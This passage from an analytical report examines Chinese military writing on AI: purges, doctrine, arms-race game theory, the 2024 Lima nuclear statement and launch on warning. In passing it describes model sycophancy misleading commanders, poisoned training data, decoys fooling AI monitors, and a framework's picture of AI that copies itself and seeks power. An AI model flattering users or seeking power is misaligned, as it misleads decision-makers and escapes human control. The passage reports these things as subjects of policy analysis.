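The theory depends on one service's sensors guiding another service's weapons, which requires the services to train together. Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in July 2025* (2025), one of a series of monthly surveys of the PLA's online articles, found very few about joint training and cited this as a sign that little takes place. The inference is weak, because the PLA has blocked foreign access to some of its newspapers and may not publicize its most realistic exercises. Xi's call for better integration of combat capabilities also hints that integration remains a problem.

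Joint command also needs experienced commanders, and Xi has removed many of them. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department, for serious violations of discipline and law. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, explains that this left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field, on a commission designed for seven. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders and that interim officers fill nearly half.

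In an August report by the Singapore broadcaster CNA (not the American research organization), *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026), observers note that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, though many other senior posts still appeared to have acting or unconfirmed holders. The purges have also affected people who develop military technology. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) covers personnel changes in the defence industry and research bodies, particularly the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

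Probasco and colleagues think the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for weak officers. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggests that continuing corruption at the top could lead the leadership to seek AI-enabled command to bypass officers it does not trust.

Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for key phrases and found almost no support for replacing human commanders. The number of articles that explicitly left the final decision or responsibility with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share insisting on human authority grew only from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. The articles are evidence of the official position, not of what commanders do or privately believe.

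Lim's most important argument is that officers who have seen their superiors disappear may exaggerate their units' readiness, and that those exaggerations then become data for the AI that is supposed to correct human misjudgement. CMC disciplinary regulations issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". *PLA Daily* often discusses flawed AI data and increasingly covers falsified reports, but Lim found no article connecting the purges to the quality of military data.

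False reporting would do much more damage to a decision aid that uses readiness reports and supply records than to software that recognizes submarines by sound. The argument also assumes that purges make officers less honest overall, though punishing fabrication could deter some of it. According to Lim, Wuthnow thinks the disruption is temporary and expects the greater danger in the late 2020s, when commanders will be better qualified but have less standing to challenge Xi's optimism about a war.

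### Whether doctrine is ahead of capability or a guide to spending

One reading is that Chinese doctrine describes capabilities well beyond what the PLA has. Bresnick's 2024 study supports this, having found a significant gap between the capabilities that Chinese authors predicted and the technology available. Another reading is that the theory reliably indicates how the PLA spends its money. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul took a position close to this in Foreign Affairs in March 2026, arguing, by Lim's account, that intelligentization is further along than most observers assume. Bresnick worked on both studies, and their conclusions differ partly because of the evidence. Experts can describe problems in journal articles, while procurement notices list what a unit wants.

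Both readings can be true, because a military can spend money on a theory for years without making it work. The evidence for the second is also incomplete. Counts of notices do not show how much the PLA spends on AI compared with ships or missiles, and most of the known contracts are small. Any modern navy would want better submarine detection, so that request would make sense without a theory of intelligentized warfare. Orders for joint human-machine command systems or cognitive warfare tools are better evidence that the theory is influencing purchases.

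Repeat orders would help show whether the prototypes of 2023 and 2024 worked. If they did, the same units should be placing larger contracts for them by now, whereas after a failure the PLA should still be issuing notices for the same things and turning to new suppliers. Exercises would provide stronger evidence, especially if several services used AI planning against an opponent free to deceive them and the PLA reported what went wrong. Nouwens proposes watching China's civilian decision-making systems, because their success would suggest that a military version was feasible.

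If false reporting is the main obstacle, as Lim argues, target recognition and undersea tracking should mature well before the decision aids that depend on officers' reports. If both advance together, the purges have done less damage to military AI than Lim expects.

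## Chinese warnings about AI in PLA Daily and in the national safety framework

The officers who write about intelligentized warfare in *PLA Daily* also warn about its risks. Some fear that a machine will misread the battlefield, and others fear that rivalry with the United States will push both countries to field machines that neither trusts. The PLA might respond by giving up some uses of AI, or it might try to fix the problems the officers describe so that it can use more AI.

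### Five risks and no remedies

Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei (2020) described five risks in *管控好智能化风险* ("Controlling the Risks of Intelligentization"), published in PLA Daily on 7 May 2020, beginning with competition. They argued that AI was still too immature to guarantee stable and predictable behaviour, but that governments would gamble on it anyway because it might bring a strategic advantage and no great power dares to fall behind. They called this a "prisoner's dilemma", the standard game theory example in which two players each act sensibly and both end up worse off.

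On reliability, they worried that having several AI systems on one battlefield would make it harder for any of the systems to interpret, and that enemies would try to break into the systems or feed them poisoned data. On autonomy, they imagined a fully automated war in which AI picks targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, and designs the strikes within moments. The other side would have less time to respond, so each side would feel much more pressure to strike first.

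That pressure can arise even if nobody wants a war. Suppose a government would lose 100 if the enemy struck first, 40 if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither side struck. If p is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, the average loss from holding back is 100 × p, so striking first looks better once p exceeds 40 per cent. If AI made surprise attacks more effective and cut the attacker's loss to 20, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent. Commanders would also have less time to find out that an alarm was false.

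Like Pang Hongliang two years earlier, Xu and Yang expected cheap unmanned forces to lower the threshold for war, but they were more alarmed by the prospect. An underwater drone can scout or attack, so an opponent may mistake a scouting mission for the start of an attack. The last risk they described was proliferation, because companies keep improving AI for civilian customers and software is much harder to track than hardware. They compared the spread of AI weapons over global networks to radioactive material scattered around the world.

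The title promises control, but Xu and Yang did not propose a remedy for any of the five risks.

### The prisoner's dilemma in numbers

Xu and Yang gave no payoffs, but hypothetical ones show what their comparison implies. Suppose China and the United States each decide every year whether to rush their military AI into service or wait until it is reliable.

| Choices | China's gain | American gain | China's lead |
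|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| China rushes, the United States waits | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| China waits, the United States rushes | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Both rush | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the United States waits, China gets 5 by rushing and 3 by waiting. If the United States rushes, China gets 1 by rushing and 0 by waiting. China therefore does better by rushing whatever the United States does, and the same is true for the United States. Both rush and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had waited.

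Restraint can be worthwhile if the two sides face the same choice every year. Suppose each side waits until the other rushes, then rushes every year afterwards. Let d be the weight a government gives to next year's gains relative to this year's. Waiting brings 3 every year, while rushing first brings 5 once and 1 every year afterwards. Waiting is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, which means d must be at least 0.5. Governments that care enough about the future can therefore restrain themselves without a world authority, provided each can see what the other has done.

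The result changes if each side cares only about its lead, shown in the last column of the table. Mutual waiting and mutual rushing are then both worth 0, so neither side gains from an agreement to wait. A side that breaks the agreement gets a lead of 5 for a year and loses nothing afterwards, so restraint isn't worthwhile however patient the two sides are.

Most governments probably care about both their own gain and their rank. Suppose each values an outcome at its own gain minus w times its rival's, where w is 0 for a government that ignores rank and 1 for one that cares only about rank. Mutual waiting is then worth 3 − 3w, rushing alone 5, and mutual rushing 1 − w. Restraint lasts only if d, the weight each government puts on the future, is at least (2 + 3w) / (4 + w). That minimum is 0.5 when w is 0 and about 0.78 when w is 0.5. If even one of the two governments cares only about rank,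 it will break the arrangement.

A government that cares only about rank also overlooks disasters that hurt both sides equally. Suppose both sides rush and cause an accident or an unintended war that lowers each side's payoff by 4, to −3. A government that counts its own gains would now rather wait, even if its rival rushed, because 0 is better than −3. A government that counts only its lead would still rush, because its lead would be 0 if it rushed and −5 if it waited.

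The Chinese indexes of comprehensive national power score countries in much this way, since each item compares a country with the leader. The State Council's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 also concerns rank. In September 2025, a military expert at the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, told Global Times that Chinese forces must actively lead the direction of military intelligentization. But Chinese leaders also want growth and social stability for their own sake, and would hardly regard a war that ruined both countries as a tie. Their w is therefore between 0 and 1, and the American w presumably is too.

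Two Chinese studies from 2025 point to further limits of the two-player game. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), argue that viewing US-Chinese rivalry as a Cold War oversimplifies the world by ignoring everyone else. Xu and Yang's fear of proliferation supports this argument, since an agreement between two governments would not bind a terrorist group with a downloaded model.

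In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), Qi Haotian classifies relations over AI by how dangerous a use is and how easily people can identify the danger. Qi finds that states that see the danger differently are not equally willing to cooperate. In the accident example, a government that expects the disaster would wait even if its rival rushed, and a rival that does not expect it would take advantage.

### What Zhang Long thinks AI cannot do

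*The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) appeared in People's Navy, the Chinese navy's newspaper, in a series that explained intelligent warfare to sailors. The China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College published the English translation. Zhang expects AI to lower the threshold of war, blur its appearance and widen the range of those who wage it. Xu and Yang describe similar dangers, but Zhang is more interested in the limits of the technology.

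Zhang argues that AI can change the form of war but not its essence, which is "the politics of bloodshed". Officers, soldiers and ordinary people still decide who wins, and wars can still be just or unjust. Zhang's advice is mainly about attitude. Zhang wants sailors to reject both contempt for military AI and the belief that it can do everything, keep war subordinate to politics, and then "seize the opportunity, win the initiative".

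None of this rules out any particular weapon. The limit is a principle of Marxist military thought rather than a finding about what machines do badly, so AI's performance could neither confirm nor disprove it. Zhang also expects networks of weapons with little or no central control to "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". In Zhang's account, people would still decide the outcome of wars but would no longer be at the centre of command.

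Another article in the series was much more enthusiastic. According to the institute's director, the author praised unmanned forces for removing the need for command and control and for striking targets deep in enemy territory. Sailors who followed the series therefore read both that AI has limits and that machines could operate without commanders.

In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a *PLA Daily* article, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng treat Zhang's limit as an open question, asking whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) might change war's nature as well as its methods. Hu is a well-known PLA war-gaming specialist whose military merit citation Xi signed, so the question has been respectable at a senior level.

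### Three stages and three risks in the 2026 article

The most detailed of these texts, *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasping How Combat Systems Evolve towards Intelligentization") (Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng, 2026), appeared in *PLA Daily* on 12 November 2026. It describes three stages of this evolution without dating them. In the first, commanders add AI to an existing force to improve particular tasks, collect data and build trust between people and machines. In the second, AI becomes indispensable and the force reorganizes around it, with fewer levels of command and some autonomy. In the third, the whole system senses, decides, coordinates and improves by itself.

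The role of people changes in three stages. At first a person is "in the loop" and approves each step. Then the person is "on the loop", supervising and able to intervene. Eventually, Sheng and co-authors think, the person may be "out of the loop". Commanders would write common rules of engagement and limits of authority in advance, and large numbers of "micro decision centres" would act on them without waiting for orders. People would still design the rules and make the final decisions. Sheng and co-authors insist that this third stage is not simply "unmanned", and that greater autonomy requires more human rules and supervision.

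They name three risks, and unlike Xu and Yang they offer remedies for each.

| Risk | What could happen | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque systems | Nobody notices a misjudgement in time, finds the cause of a failure or can say who is responsible | Verify systems throughout their life; allow their use only after stability tests; make outputs traceable; add human checkpoints and pass decisions to people when the system's confidence is low |
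| Fragile networks | Poisoned data, cyberattacks or deceptive signals disable one part, and automatic decisions spread the failure | Replace chains with distributed networks; make sensing, deciding and striking into modules that work on many platforms; use AI to detect and isolate faults |
| An arms race beyond control | Autonomous offensive weapons make war easier to start, increase misjudgement and undermine strategic stability while international rules lag behind | Establish final human control; regulate for safety, technology and ethics together; build a widely accepted framework with red lines for military AI |

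The remedies for opaque systems are sensible but conflict with the article's proposal that a force's AI keep learning during combat. Sheng and co-authors want this because the side that adapts faster grows stronger the longer a war lasts. A stability test before use covers only the system as it was when tested. After a week of learning from an enemy who is trying to mislead it, the system may behave quite differently, and nobody will have time to repeat the test.

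Passing uncertain cases to a person also works only if the system can detect when it is uncertain, and a good decoy makes it give a wrong answer with high confidence. The proposed use of AI to monitor the network for faults partly addresses this, though an enemy could try to deceive the monitor too.

The authors call for red lines in the arms race, but they do not name a forbidden weapon or a decision that must always belong to a person, or explain how one state would check another. Earlier in the article, they describe competition between states as one of the forces driving intelligentization and as a reason to keep a lead. They also write that commanders must answer changes brought by intelligent technology with more advanced intelligent technology, which they sum up as *yi zhi ke zhi*, "use intelligence to defeat intelligence".

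Officers could sincerely hold both ideas. Those who believe that only a smarter system can stop a smart one cannot safely disarm alone, and would want red lines that apply to everybody. But the PLA can carry out their first two sets of remedies by itself, and doing so would make it readier to use AI. Only the third set, which is the vaguest, depends on an agreement.

### Unreliable machines and flattering ones

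The same worries appear across a much larger body of Chinese military writing. In the 2023 *PLA Daily* articles that Takagi surveyed, some writers feared that accidental or deliberate bias in training data would make weapons malfunction, and that unmanned weapons would strike first without anyone intending it. Others thought military operations might move too fast for political leaders to follow, allowing a crisis to escalate before they could stop it. Some worried that machines, which have no empathy, might violate the laws of war by killing civilians indiscriminately. The remedies they proposed included keeping a person in the loop and preventing flaws in design and manufacture.

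The experts Bresnick studied worried that insufficiently trustworthy AI could lead to civilian deaths, attacks on friendly forces and escalation. These worries may encourage restraint only until the technology becomes more reliable. Greater reliability would not resolve Xu and Yang's concern about first strikes in the same way, because a fast, accurate system could make a surprise attack more tempting than a clumsy one would.

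In 2026 a contributor to *PLA Daily* warned about AI "sycophancy", the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are plainly mistaken. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the contributor thought it far more dangerous in war than in daily life. A model that helps to assess intelligence or run war games might confirm the plan a commander already prefers and leave out the alternatives. The danger seems particularly serious for the PLA, whose officers have reason to fear contradicting their superiors, though this is an inference from the purges.

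PLA Daily often covers technical problems with AI. Lim counted about 340 of its articles that connected AI with the quality or management of data, including nine in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Some authors gave warnings detailed enough to guide an engineer, such as that skewed training data could make a model direct fire at secondary targets, or that narrow data could produce systems that score well in tests but perform badly in the field.

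### Loss of control in civilian policy

The main civilian statement is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's national standards committee for cybersecurity issued in September 2024 and revised in September 2025. The framework is guidance for developers, service providers and users, with no legal force of its own, and it sets no rules for the PLA. The committee sorted risks into those from the technology, such as opaque models and poisoned data, and those from its use, and matched them with technical and administrative measures. It also advised users in important sectors not to rely entirely on AI for decisions and to be able to switch back to people or older systems if the AI failed.

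The 2024 version of the framework lists loss of control among the ethical risks. The committee described a future AI that acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with people for control. The 2025 revision gave the subject more prominence by adding a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control.

Opening the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, Xi said that measures against loss of control should keep pace with the technology and that AI should remain "always under human control". Xinhua's commentary of 19 July quotes him asking for laws and repeating his 2025 call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

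Xi also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The Xinhua commentators added that the purpose of making AI trustworthy was to help it develop in a healthy and orderly way, not to shackle it. They did not mention weapons. In the same speech, Xi opposed states that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others, a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology controls.

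The Chinese word *shikong* (loss of control) covers several dangers. In the civilian framework, it includes a machine taking power from people. Sheng and co-authors use it for a runaway arms race and for technology that spreads or is open to abuse. A promise to prevent *shikong* could therefore refer to different dangers, just as a promise of *anquan* could mean safety or security.

Some civilian scholars go further than the officials. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance", 2025), Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, asks designers to plan for an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl nuclear accident, with safety thresholds, worst-case scenarios and backup systems. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued in an interview that safety should be the top priority in work on superintelligence. China Daily published the interview in English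 as *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the headline "Better slow than sorry". Neither Zhang nor Sheng and co-authors suggest that the PLA should slow down.

### Whether the warnings hold anything back

There is little public evidence that warnings about AI have restrained policy by leading the PLA to delay or give up something it could otherwise have had, and the events of March 2026 suggest a different use for them. On 10 March, Zhang Xiaogang, the spokesperson for the military delegation to the legislature, listed intelligentization among the priorities for defence spending, alongside mechanization and informatization. According to Guo Yuandan's *国防支出首提“智能化”* ("Defence Spending Mentions 'Intelligentization' for the First Time", 2026), this was the first time the list had included intelligentization.

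The next day, defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin warned about military AI when asked about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' technology. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) quotes Jiang as calling for human control of all relevant weapon systems. According to Global Times, Jiang said that giving algorithms power over life and death might make the disaster in the film *The Terminator* come true. Jiang also opposed the use of AI to seek "absolute military hegemony".

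Liu reported that the *PLA Daily* commentator who saw a turning point in the Iran war also called the military's embrace of AI "inevitable" and urged faster integration. The war had raised concerns about AI's role in killing, so the commentator could have drawn the opposite lesson.

In Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University describes a "cautious official posture" towards AI in the armed forces, and other analysts say that China is choosing its projects carefully. But according to Yi, Chinese scholars also openly acknowledge that their country cannot yet close the overall gap with the United States in military AI. A military that is behind has to be selective whether or not it worries about safety, so selectivity alone is weak evidence of restraint.

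The insistence on human authority seems the most likely to be a real limit. On 3 December 2026 a contributor to *PLA Daily* again argued that human judgement is irreplaceable in decisions about war and that people must bear final responsibility. Lim found that authors defend the commander's role in operational terms more than 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. After years of such articles, officers would find it awkward to abandon the position.

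How much the principle forbids depends on what "final" means. If a person must approve each strike, the PLA cannot build the third stage that Sheng and co-authors describe. If people only need to write the rules beforehand, the PLA can build that stage and still claim that people are in control. The published texts allow both interpretations, but the 2026 article clearly favours the second.

Another *PLA Daily* column, *军规先于算法* ("Military Rules Before Algorithms"), published on 1 October 2026, starts from the premise that a technical advantage does not turn into combat power by itself. On that reasoning, an army writes rules for AI so that it can use AI to fight better.

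The military warnings mostly amount to an engineering checklist. Both countries would be safer if the PLA followed it, testing its systems throughout their life and referring doubtful cases to people. The short deadlines in the procurement notices of 2023 and 2024 left little room for that. Later notices that required independent testing, or gave suppliers time for it, would show that officers were using the checklist.

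Chinese scholars who take the dangers of an arms race most seriously still recommend that China compete. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The Impact of American Military AI on China–US Strategic Stability"), blame the United States for a growing risk of first strikes and an AI arms race. They advise China to greatly improve its intelligentized combat power while promoting global rules and looking for common interests with Washington. In prisoner's dilemma terms, they want China to rush while proposing that both sides wait. American planners who reasoned the same way about China would give their own government the same advice.

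## The 2024 Biden-Xi nuclear statement and the Chinese debate on AI and escalation

When Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The PLA officers who call for red lines on military AI do not name any decision that must always belong to a person.

### What the two leaders agreed in Lima

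The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting and signed no joint text. According to the White House, the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese foreign ministry's account has a matching sentence, with *renlei kongzhi* for "human control", but neither account defines control. Both also commit the two countries to developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

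The United States had already made a broader commitment on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, the Pentagon pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Lima wording covers the decision, but not the information behind it or the steps that carry it out.

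The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it leaves out early warning. If software mistakes a radar track for an incoming missile and a leader orders retaliation, a person has still made the decision. The statement also leaves out targeting, since AI could choose the targets, assign the warheads and draft the options from which a leader picks. Nor does it cover conventional attacks on nuclear forces. AI could guide ordinary missiles or underwater drones to silos, submarines and radars, and the country under attack could lose its means of retaliation without anyone deciding to use a nuclear weapon. In November 2026, the two governments reached an understanding on the wider subject of human involvement in military decisions.

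Neither government can check that the other is keeping the Lima promise. The accounts provide for no inspections, data exchanges or body to hear complaints. Adding them would be hard, because a command system that waits for a human order may look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. An inspector who learned enough to tell them apart would also learn how to disable the system. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What Exactly Did China and the US Discuss on AI?"), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear warheads, which inspectors and satellites can count.

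Verifying the Lima promise matters less if both sides want to keep it anyway. Xi has spent years concentrating military authority in his own hands and is unlikely to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A leader would be most tempted to do so if he feared that a surprise attack would kill the leadership before it could order retaliation. A system that launched automatically after losing contact with the capital would deter such an attack, but it would also break the promise.

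### No first use, a larger arsenal and launch on warning

Since its first nuclear test in October 1964, China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. The United States has not made the same promise. A no-first-use policy deters an attack only if enough weapons would survive it to retaliate, so any technology that helps an enemy find those weapons makes the policy riskier.

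For decades China kept a small nuclear arsenal and relied on hiding it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had 290 warheads in 2019. In a December 2025 report, the Pentagon put the number in the low 600s for 2024 and said it expected more than 1,000 by 2030. *US intelligence agencies tie Chinese explosive test*, a CNN report by Cohen and Atwood, cites unnamed sources who said American agencies believe China is developing a new generation of nuclear weapons and has carried out at least one covert explosive test. The sources also described a debate in Washington over whether Beijing has changed its nuclear strategy.

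AI could encourage China to build a larger arsenal without any change in strategy. Suppose China has 100 missiles that can reach the United States, an American first strike would destroy 80 per cent of them, and missile defences would stop half of the rest. Twenty missiles would survive and ten would arrive. If AI helped the attacker to destroy 95 per cent, five would survive and only two or three would arrive. With 300 missiles, seven or eight would arrive even if the first strike destroyed 95 per cent. A Chinese planner who expected AI to make missiles easier to find would therefore want many more of them, and American officials could take the increase as a sign of aggressive intent.

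The other remedy is to launch sooner. Under "launch on warning", a country fires its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The Academy's 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* allows for this if China has confirmed that an enemy has launched nuclear missiles at it, and treats it as compatible with no first use. Beijing has not announced a change in posture, but the Pentagon has reported for several years that the PLA is moving towards launch on warning, which the PLA calls "early warning counterstrike". According to the Pentagon's 2025 report, Chinese satellites can detect a missile launch within about 90 seconds, and an alert can reach a command centre in three or four minutes.

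A long-range missile from the United States takes about half an hour to reach China, which would leave Chinese leaders roughly 25 minutes to respond after the alert. A missile launched from a submarine much closer to the coast might leave them fewer than ten. AI could sort satellite and radar signals faster, giving leaders more time to decide and possibly saving them from a rushed mistake, but it could also cause a mistake.

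The danger depends on how often the system gives false alarms. Suppose it never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on any day in peacetime is one in a million, there would be ten real alarms and about 1,000 false ones in ten million days, so only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real. If a crisis raised the daily chance of an attack to one in 1,000, there would be ten real alarms and one false one in 10,000 days, and about 91 per cent would be real. But if jamming and decoys also made false alarms ten times as common, there would be ten of each, and only half would be real.

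Nobody could know these rates with confidence, because there is no data from a nuclear missile attack. The shortage of combat data that Chinese experts complain about is most extreme here. China's no-first-use policy gives little protection against a false alarm. A country that rides out an attack knows that nuclear weapons have exploded on its soil. If China instead launched on warning and its sensors were wrong, it would be the first to use nuclear weapons while believing that it was retaliating.

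### Jia and Wang's case that nuclear stability will hold

Chinese scholars disagree about whether AI threatens a country's ability to retaliate. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), of China Foreign Affairs University and Peking University, think the threat is small. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance"), they criticize earlier studies for generalizing from a few spectacular cases, such as AlphaGo's victories at Go. They instead examine how AI affects a force's units, its structure and the process of fighting.

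They emphasize how long units take to replace. The American F-22 took about 15 years to go from a prototype's first flight to initial service, and its pilots need around five years of training, so a force that loses such aircraft cannot replace them during a short war. Drones avoid much of that delay because their software can be copied.

Jia and Wang agree with the theorists of system confrontation that an enemy can paralyse a force by hitting its critical nodes. But cheap autonomous drones can form a network with no centre, in which the surviving drones take over the work of those destroyed. AI also speeds up the OODA loop, and Jia and Wang see the largest gain in the decision step, because pilots are slower than the sensors that inform them.

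Unlike the bolder theorists of intelligentization, Jia and Wang call AI an "enabler" of informatized warfare, not the start of a new form of war. They still think it will strengthen conventional deterrence, each side's ability to discourage an attack by threatening unacceptable losses without nuclear weapons. Drones can strike an enemy's nodes more effectively, but they cannot replace a country's own, because distant operations still need airfields and carriers, and powerful radars still need large antennas. China and the United States could therefore do each other more damage, which Jia and Wang expect to make both more cautious.

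This part of Jia and Wang's argument is weak. The threat of mutual damage restrains both sides only if the victim can hit back after losing its nodes. If one side could destroy most of the other's airfields, carriers and radars in the opening hours, it would suffer much less in return, and both would have a reason to strike first in a crisis. Jia and Wang suggest that surviving drone swarms might one day carry out a limited second strike, perhaps against civilian infrastructure, but they present this as a distant possibility. Until then, their premises are at least as good a reason to fear first strikes, as Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei did in *PLA Daily* the same year, as to expect stability.

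Their argument about nuclear weapons is stronger because it rests on physical limits. AI can only interpret signals that a sensor has picked up, and some hypersonic weapons may fly too low and give off too little heat for existing American sensors to detect. Drones with conventional explosives cannot break a hardened silo. Mobile launchers can be hidden in mountain tunnels deep inside a country, beyond the range of most drones, and there are too few underwater drones to find every missile submarine in an ocean. After the first minutes of flight, ballistic missiles move too fast for drones to intercept. AI could help existing defences recognize targets, but it would not make their interceptors cheaper or more reliable.

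Jia and Wang conclude that each nuclear power would still be able to retaliate, so none would have a motive to strike first. They add that a state with a secure second strike has no need to launch on warning, so AI would not shorten the time its leaders have to decide. China's reported move towards launch on warning is hard to reconcile with this reasoning. Chinese leaders may be less confident than Jia and Wang that China's missiles would survive a first strike, or they may want the option for another reason, such as matching American and Russian practice.

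Some of Jia and Wang's other premises are weaker now than they were in 2020. They described AI as a tool suited to tasks with clear rules and measurable goals, and doubted that existing systems could develop directly into general AI, though they conceded that the technology might advance suddenly. Today's models handle much looser tasks, and such a model might help an attacker combine months of satellite images, radio signals and maintenance records to work out where launchers are hidden. This does not affect their claims about silos and missile speed.

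They name two dangers that could upset the balance. One is a state in conventional decline that gambles on its nuclear advantage. The other is the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces, for which they quote an example from Zhao Tong and Li Bin, two Chinese arms-control specialists. An American underwater drone may be hunting only China's attack submarines, but it is equally dangerous to China's nuclear missile submarines. Beijing could fear for its deterrent and respond forcefully, Washington could take the response as a provocation, and the conflict could escalate even if every Chinese missile submarine was safe.

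### Liu and Li's case that AI weakens deterrence

Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), of Shanghai International Studies University, reach the opposite conclusion in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* ("The Trend towards AI in American Military Strategy and Its Effects"). They argue that military AI could break the "balance of nuclear terror", for three reasons.

They argue that a surprise attack by autonomous weapons might be untraceable, and a government cannot threaten to punish an attacker it cannot identify. New technology also makes existing weapons deadlier and creates new ways to attack, which widens the range of hostile acts a state might risk if it expects to escape blame. Finally, they think competition in these technologies is "winner takes all", so each power will rush to build more and stronger systems and the situation may slip out of control.

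The point about attribution applies much better to some attacks than to others. Satellites would detect where a ballistic missile came from, whoever or whatever launched it. A drone from an unmarked ship or an attack on a power grid is harder to trace, but nuclear weapons have never deterred such acts well. The argument would matter most for an anonymous attack on nuclear forces themselves, such as when a submarine disappeared and nobody knew whether the cause was an accident or an enemy drone.

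The claim that the winner takes all is also open to doubt. Liu and Li write elsewhere in the article that AI spreads easily and that weaker states can use it to offset a stronger army, as they think Ukraine has done against Russia. If so, a lead in AI may not last long. But the belief that a lead is decisive is dangerous even if it is false, because governments that hold it will race to get ahead.

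### Why the conclusions differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the fact that the two studies ask different questions.

| Question | Jia and Wang | Liu and Li | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker destroy a major power's nuclear forces? | No, because of distance, hardened silos and missile speed | They assume AI can upset the balance but do not analyse the forces | Results of attempts to track mobile launchers and submarines, which are mostly secret |
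| Will the victim know who attacked? | Not part of their argument | Perhaps not | The record of tracing drone attacks and cyberattacks |
| Does stronger military AI make war less likely? | Yes, because each side can do more damage | No, because rivals race and hostile acts become more tempting | Whether leads in military AI last, and how states behave in crises |

Both views could be partly right. A country's missiles could remain safe while drones and cyberattacks made small clashes more frequent, and any of those clashes could escalate. Jia and Wang would call this situation stable because they define strategic stability by the survival of nuclear forces, but Liu and Li would not.

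The two studies also use different kinds of evidence. Jia and Wang work through the engineering step by step. Liu and Li give nuclear deterrence one paragraph in an article about American strategy, drawing on a Chinese study of American military AI and a Chinese commentary on work by RAND. Jia and Wang's reasoning is therefore easier to test, so its weak points are easier to find.

More recent Chinese work, including warnings by Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao in 2025 and by Sheng Fei and co-authors in November 2026, is closer to Liu and Li's view. The greater alarm may be due to stronger AI. It may also be due to the choice of subject, because Liu and Li, like Ding and Jiang, write about American programmes, whose dangers Chinese authors have little reason to play down.

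### Controlling the course of a war

PLA strategists believe a government can control escalation. Their textbooks teach "war control", which means deliberately managing how a conflict begins, how far and how fast it spreads, and when it ends. Commanders are supposed to seize the initiative and use enough force to reach a political goal without letting the war grow beyond it. The idea is prudent in some ways, since it makes military action serve a limited aim.

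Foreign analysts worry that it also makes PLA officers too confident. In *Managing Conflict* (2016), a survey of this literature, Alison Kaufman and Daniel Hartnett of the American research organization CNA warned that the United States might see some of the steps PLA authors recommend for containing a crisis as escalation. A sudden show of force that Chinese commanders intended as a signal to stop could look to American commanders like preparation for an attack.

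Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel's *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), based on Chinese texts and interviews, found that Chinese strategists doubted anyone could keep a nuclear war limited, which made them reluctant to use nuclear weapons at all. But they were confident that a conventional war with the United States would not become nuclear, and so might miss signs that it was about to. American experts worried more about unintended nuclear use and less about limiting it afterwards. In a war, Chinese commanders might therefore take conventional risks that alarmed Americans, and American leaders might respond with a small nuclear strike, even though Chinese leaders doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited.

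AI could add to Chinese confidence that escalation can be controlled. If a program drafts plans and predicts the enemy's response to each, escalation starts to look like something a commander can adjust. The predictions would be based on exercises and simulations rather than a real war between nuclear powers, and a sycophantic model might favour the response the commander hoped for. If both sides relied on such programs, each could be sure that it could control the war.

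Not all PLA authors are confident, and some in Takagi's survey fear runaway escalation. Foreign analysts can also overestimate China's readiness to escalate, as the war-gamers Morris described did.

### The Chinese cargo ship

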